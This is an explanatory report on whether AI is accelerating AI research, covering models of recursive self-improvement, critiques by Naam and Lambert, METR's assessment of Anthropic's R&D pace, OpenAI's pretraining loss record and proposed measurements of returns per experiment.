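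Suppose each doubling of the time horizon makes ten new improvements possible, and each improvement adds 0.12 of a doubling to the next model. The next model then gains 1.2 doublings. Those make twelve more improvements possible, so its successor gains 1.44 doublings. If each doubling makes only six improvements possible, successive models gain 0.72, 0.52 and 0.37 doublings, and the gains after the first doubling add up to only about 2.6 doublings, however many generations follow.

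Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away therefore depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for the current agents. The agents could stall even in a field with many undiscovered improvements if most of these were far too difficult for them. People could restart the process by finding some of the difficult improvements themselves or by scaling up the next model.

When agents learn less from each experiment, they take longer to find the improvements within their reach, which only delays the next generation. But some improvements are so small that agents can't do enough runs to distinguish them from noise. Those are effectively out of reach, and if there are many of them, the gains can fall below one doubling per doubling. Cunningham and Shetty call their dynamic model a proof of concept, and nobody has counted how many improvements there are at each level of difficulty.

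### Hardening and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the loop's strength from its speed. The strength is a reproduction number, like the one that describes whether an epidemic spreads:

R = χa/σ

In the ratio R = aχ/σ, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity, and χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Suppose a small gain would raise research productivity by 3%, a third of that effect is lost, and further progress becomes 1.6% harder. R is then 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, so the effects of the gain grow from one development cycle to the next. If half is lost instead, R is about 0.94 and the effects shrink.

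The delay τ is the time an improvement takes to raise research productivity. It doesn't change R, but it limits how fast the effects can grow. Even with practically unlimited research effort, they can multiply by at most R per cycle. With an R of 1.25, the limit is 1.56 times a year if a cycle takes six months, and 1.25 times if it takes a year.

Longer waits for experiments or a constant reduction in research productivity therefore slow the amplification but don't prevent it. R can fall below 1 if learning fades as the field matures, which raises σ, or if lessons aren't carried into the next model, which lowers χ.

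Burtsev simulated several feedback strengths with a half-year delay. The table shows how long AI takes to reach AGI (broad human-level competence) and then superintelligence. The highest values of R are calculated from the formula.

| Feedback strength, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
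| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the first row to match expert surveys and chose the feedback strengths to produce different outcomes, so the rows are not forecasts. But the table shows that feedback can have a large effect without a runaway process. In the third row, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, yet AGI arrives eleven years earlier than without feedback.

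In every scenario, R eventually falls towards 0 as research approaches the limit of current methods. A new kind of method could move the limit and start another period of amplification. Companies can also amplify one another's progress. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, their combined R is 1.1.

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the infinite doublings in 275 days are possible only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a week, at most 39 cycles fit into that period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for instance if capability doubled in one cycle, quadrupled in the next and grew sixteenfold in the one after. Ord considers it highly unlikely that companies can keep shortening the cycle indefinitely,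 so the period of fastest acceleration would probably end when cycles stop getting shorter.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists set out a more general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities:

- r, or how much software efficiency rises with cumulative research
- how much research effort rises with AI capability
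- how much AI capability rises with software efficiency

Each factor compares percentage changes, and progress accelerates without more people or chips if the product of the factors is above 1. The simpler threshold of r = 1 assumes that AI labour grows in step with software, so that the last two factors multiply to exactly 1. If they multiply to 0.5, r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

Limits on learning can affect r, as research becomes harder, or the second quantity. If people already learn almost as much from experiments as is possible, a more capable model may add little to research beyond faster and cheaper thinking.

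The economists made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. By these estimates, the loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain acceleration, though the paper cites evidence that it has been getting stronger.

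In a July 2026 research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration, so they can't rule out a rapid and extended one.

A loop can also stay above the threshold only temporarily. Suppose a model's training cost is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would double overall efficiency, but any further gains would require improving the other process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts. It also considers lasting acceleration in narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms, that does little for the rest of the economy.

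However, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop could sustain acceleration even when software improvements alone would not, but the economists expect it to work more slowly.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the current loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam cites the same economic model, but the model's own calibration requires a loop only about 1.7 times as strong as the current one. The gap shows how much the answer depends on the inputs.

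Naam also argues that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that it may take better AI just to do so, and that no runaway acceleration is visible. But growing resource needs don't rule out acceleration. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of software takes 78% more research than the last, but AI labour grows by 100%, so progress still speeds up. The lack of visible acceleration is also weak evidence against it, because in Burtsev's model a loop that has just passed the threshold looks like ordinary progress at first.

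In a later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that extrapolations of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google did. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. These results are good evidence that full automation is further away than those forecasts imply, but they give little information about r, which determines whether progress would accelerate once automation arrived.

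Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says better data are needed. Noah Smith, who published the first article on the blog *Noahpinion*, remains undecided because the case rests on many assumptions. He also doubts that the answer matters much, since AI is improving very quickly either way.

### Lambert's losses at each step

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI improves AI research but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that a runaway loop requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings larger gains than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute.

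One reason self-improvement could slow is that agents work best when they have a single score to improve, such as test loss. A lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together across many measures. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially in doing so without damaging other abilities. An agent could therefore improve its score quickly while adding little to the next model's ability to do research.

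Some evidence points the other way. Srikanth and colleagues' research agent, which rewrites itself, made gains that carried over to other benchmarks, although those benchmarks also had clear scores.

Losses also don't have to stop a feedback loop. Suppose each improvement would lead to 1.5 further improvements of the same size if nothing went wrong. Losing 20% of them leaves 1.2, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly. Losing 40% leaves 0.9, and the gains die away. Lambert doesn't put a number on the losses, so whether AI research is above or below the threshold of 1 can't be determined from his argument.

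Lambert's claim that waste grows with the number of agents is a bigger problem for a runaway loop than a constant loss would be. If a thousand agents waste 20% of their work and a million waste 60%, the same loop could pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen pointed out that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI research, because the number of people can't grow with each discovery the way the number of automated researchers can.

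## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

If AI already makes AI research faster, AI companies' records should show it. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to some of its records, and OpenAI published its own figures.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work done between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

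Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the index's growth since October 2025 as a multiple of its earlier growth.

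| Analysis | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Such an index has no natural unit, so an analyst who spaces the hardest tasks further apart will find faster recent progress in the same test results. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

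METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, an 80% share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. If the overall pace is 1.4 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

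### What METR found about bottlenecks

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent it. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which ones METR considered or how it tested for them.

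Even taken at face value, the finding describes only the company's overall progress. The company could be learning less from each experiment and making up for it by running more.

Anthropic also redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. METR says these redactions covered most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers move faster.

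The measurements focus on well-specified tasks, many of which have answers that a program can check. Such tasks are easier to train on as well as to measure, so acceleration on them may not extend to choosing research questions or interpreting ambiguous results. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on a growing number of its benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

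### Other explanations for the faster pace

A larger model could have caused a one-time jump in the scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well. The acceleration is still substantial under this fit, but smaller than it would be without the jump.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause in a comment posted after the assessment. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic had no such break until late 2025. Its acceleration might therefore be the same one-time change, arriving a year later. In that case AI assistance would deserve much less than 80% of the credit.

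Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows five attempts and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting, so the acceleration may have been strongest on the kinds of task that companies trained their models to do.

METR had staff interviews and redacted data that these critics lacked, so its judgement about AI's share of the speed-up may rest on good evidence. But its own interviewees disagreed, and one said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

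### Faster progress with less learned per experiment

Another interviewee told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. If researchers had been testing their most promising ideas first, the extra ideas should succeed less often.

AI can speed up a company's measured progress even while returns per experiment fall sharply. Suppose a team had time to test ten ideas a month, each with a 20% chance of working, and AI now lets it test thirty more, each with a 5% chance. Expected successes rise from 2 to 3.5 a month, so progress is 75% faster, but the hit rate falls from 20% to about 9%. If every test gives a clear yes or no, the average information per experiment also falls, from 0.72 bits to 0.40.

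Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. To estimate how much this could speed up research, Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, their output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Because research also needs computing power, Kwa raises this to the power 0.55, a weight suggested by Greenblatt, and gets a research speed-up of 1.77.

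AI may also write longer code for the same function. Dividing the code increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough correction for this, lowers the research speed-up to about 1.5. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, such as an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have drawn by hand. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) separates speed from value because people may do extra tasks that AI handles quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

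Kwa's calculation is rough, and others at METR disagree with it. But it includes no improvement in research taste, so much of the acceleration could come from coding alone.

### OpenAI's finished research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that between January and July its agents had generally become more likely to finish the tasks researchers gave them, both easier and harder ones. According to Udinmwen, the company's agents succeed far more often at checking training runs than at complex coding for inference.

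If agents doubled their success rate on three-hour tasks from 25% to 50%, and a researcher had to redo every failure, the expected human time per task would fall by only a third, from 2.25 hours to 1.5. Longer tasks also still need supervision. In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used a classifier to judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, so the success rates may not apply to research whose results are hard to check.

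Tasks differ in how they affect learning. Catching a broken training run raises the amount learned per unit of compute, while writing a script faster only lets the experiment start sooner. Faster inference code reduces the compute needed to run automated researchers. It also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many attempts.

Few of the delegated tasks involve choosing what to study. Very little of the text and code that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The evidence that agents remove practical obstacles is stronger. One of the main internal support channels now gets fewer questions, and one team stopped holding help sessions because fewer researchers came.

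In August, after OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which showed how scarce compute was. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the GPUs, though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable than the original ones.

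### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring progress in the underlying models, because it excludes the reinforcement learning that follows. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well thirteen OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's code that was kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other training methods make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

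In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, each year removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor, so the yearly fall gets smaller. For the yearly fall to become seven times as large, the yearly growth factor must rise to roughly its seventh power. Effective compute that had been doubling each year would now have to grow about 128-fold a year, or about 17-fold if it had been growing by a factor of 1.5.

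Earlier progress was unusually slow, which makes the break easier to explain. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used its accumulated computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

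On that account, the date of the drop is weak evidence of when researchers learned what they needed. A team that makes one useful discovery a month for two years and then puts all 24 into one model will appear to make no progress for two years and then improve suddenly, even though its experiments were equally productive throughout.

The measurement also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small and that a change in how models split text into tokens may have affected the scores. The sample consists of code, so a company could also lower this loss by training on more code, without improving as much in other areas.

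The capabilities of OpenAI's models also did not improve seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two capability indices show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which a measure of single predictions would miss.

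### Kaplan on algorithms and the limits of loss

In reply, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

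This agrees with METR's finding that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because finding better algorithms takes experiments, so a company can train its final models with modest amounts of compute and still need a very large amount to test ideas.

Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan finds loss useful for research, for instance in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but gives three reasons not to trust it as the basis of a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies can easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but very different capability scores, which supports the first reason. Lorica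 mentions that Anthropic is also concerned that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

### Which explanations fit the records

The most direct evidence is for running more experiments. Anthropic's researchers describe trying ideas they would once have skipped, and OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August. This approach suits some kinds of research especially well. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find just by training on different data and comparing the results.

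Fewer bugs probably helped too, since OpenAI's researchers increasingly use agents to monitor runs and solve technical problems. Neither company has published the share of experiments that fail because of mistakes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The evidence that AI has improved the choice of experiments is weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", according to Kwa. METR found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff reported early signs of such contributions. Advice from models may have improved researchers' choices, but the published figures don't separate this effect from faster coding.

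METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute available for each research team's experiments, so more compute could still be an explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI says its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. Larger runs probably explain part of the company's drop in loss.

Training aimed at the benchmarks could inflate AECI, but it can't directly explain the loss record, which covers base models that have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. If such training did contribute to AECI, part of the measured gain would come from a change in what Anthropic trained for rather than from its researchers learning more.

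### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra asks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers must be working if capabilities improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities depend on both training compute and software, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If software used to provide two thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast, since ⅓ + ⅔ × 2.5 = 2. If it provided half, it must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

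Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas model. With compute on its old path, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must be worth 4 to 9 times as much. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up easy improvements sooner.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. This table applies her first two steps to METR's estimates, with software providing between half and two thirds of earlier growth.

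| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.4–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 2.9 | 3.9–4.8 | 15–23 |

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report working about 12 times faster with internal models. That figure comes from informal polls where people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) gave a staff survey little weight, partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

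If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the acceleration compounds. With this compounding, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Pachocki expects that a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

The data so far show a single change of pace. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores as rising along a roughly straight line before and after that change, as far as one can tell from sparse and noisy data. A one-time gain from reasoning models or coding agents would produce that pattern. Compounding gains should bend the line further upwards, but a year of data from a handful of models may be too little to reveal this.

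Cotra argues that faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. For progress to accelerate further, that contribution must grow faster still. Whether it does depends on the returns to software research, r, which no company has published a measurement of.

It is also hard to tell from current evidence whether fixed compute will limit the pace of research. With ten times the labour, research would run at nearly the same speed whether or not fixed compute eventually capped it at 32 times today's pace, and METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish the two cases. The forecasts diverge only with much more labour.

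Still, the acceleration is evidence against the strictest view of compute limits, which holds that more labour adds nothing without more experiments. It also surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Data that would measure returns per experiment

A company could measure returns per experiment by dividing confirmed efficiency gains by the number of experiments and by the GPU-hours they used. It would need to count failed runs and check that the gains hold in large models. If experiments triple while confirmed gains double, the company progresses twice as fast but learns a third less of practical value from each experiment. It should report results separately by experiment size so that many small experiments don't distort the average. It should also count each gain in the quarter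 when the team ran the experiment, because counting it at the model's release would create jumps like the one in OpenAI's loss.

Researchers could measure information as well as improvement by recording a probability of success before each run. If their forecasts are accurate, a clear test of an idea with a 50% chance of success gives 1 bit of information on average, and a test of one with a 95% chance gives 0.29 bits. A fall in the average number of bits per experiment would show that experiments were becoming more predictable, even in months when a few large successes kept progress fast.

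Two further tests could separate the causes. The company could let AI choose half of the experiments from a shared list and researchers choose the other half. The same agents would write all the code, and each half would get the same GPU budget, so any difference in results would come from who chose the experiments. The company could also take random samples of failed experiments from 2024 and 2026, check the code and rerun them. If a larger share of the 2024 failures then succeeded, bugs had caused more good ideas to fail in 2024 than in 2026.

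Anthropic already has estimates of algorithmic progress, which METR saw before the company redacted them. It could publish gains per experiment and per GPU-hour as an index, with the first quarter set to 100, without revealing its methods.
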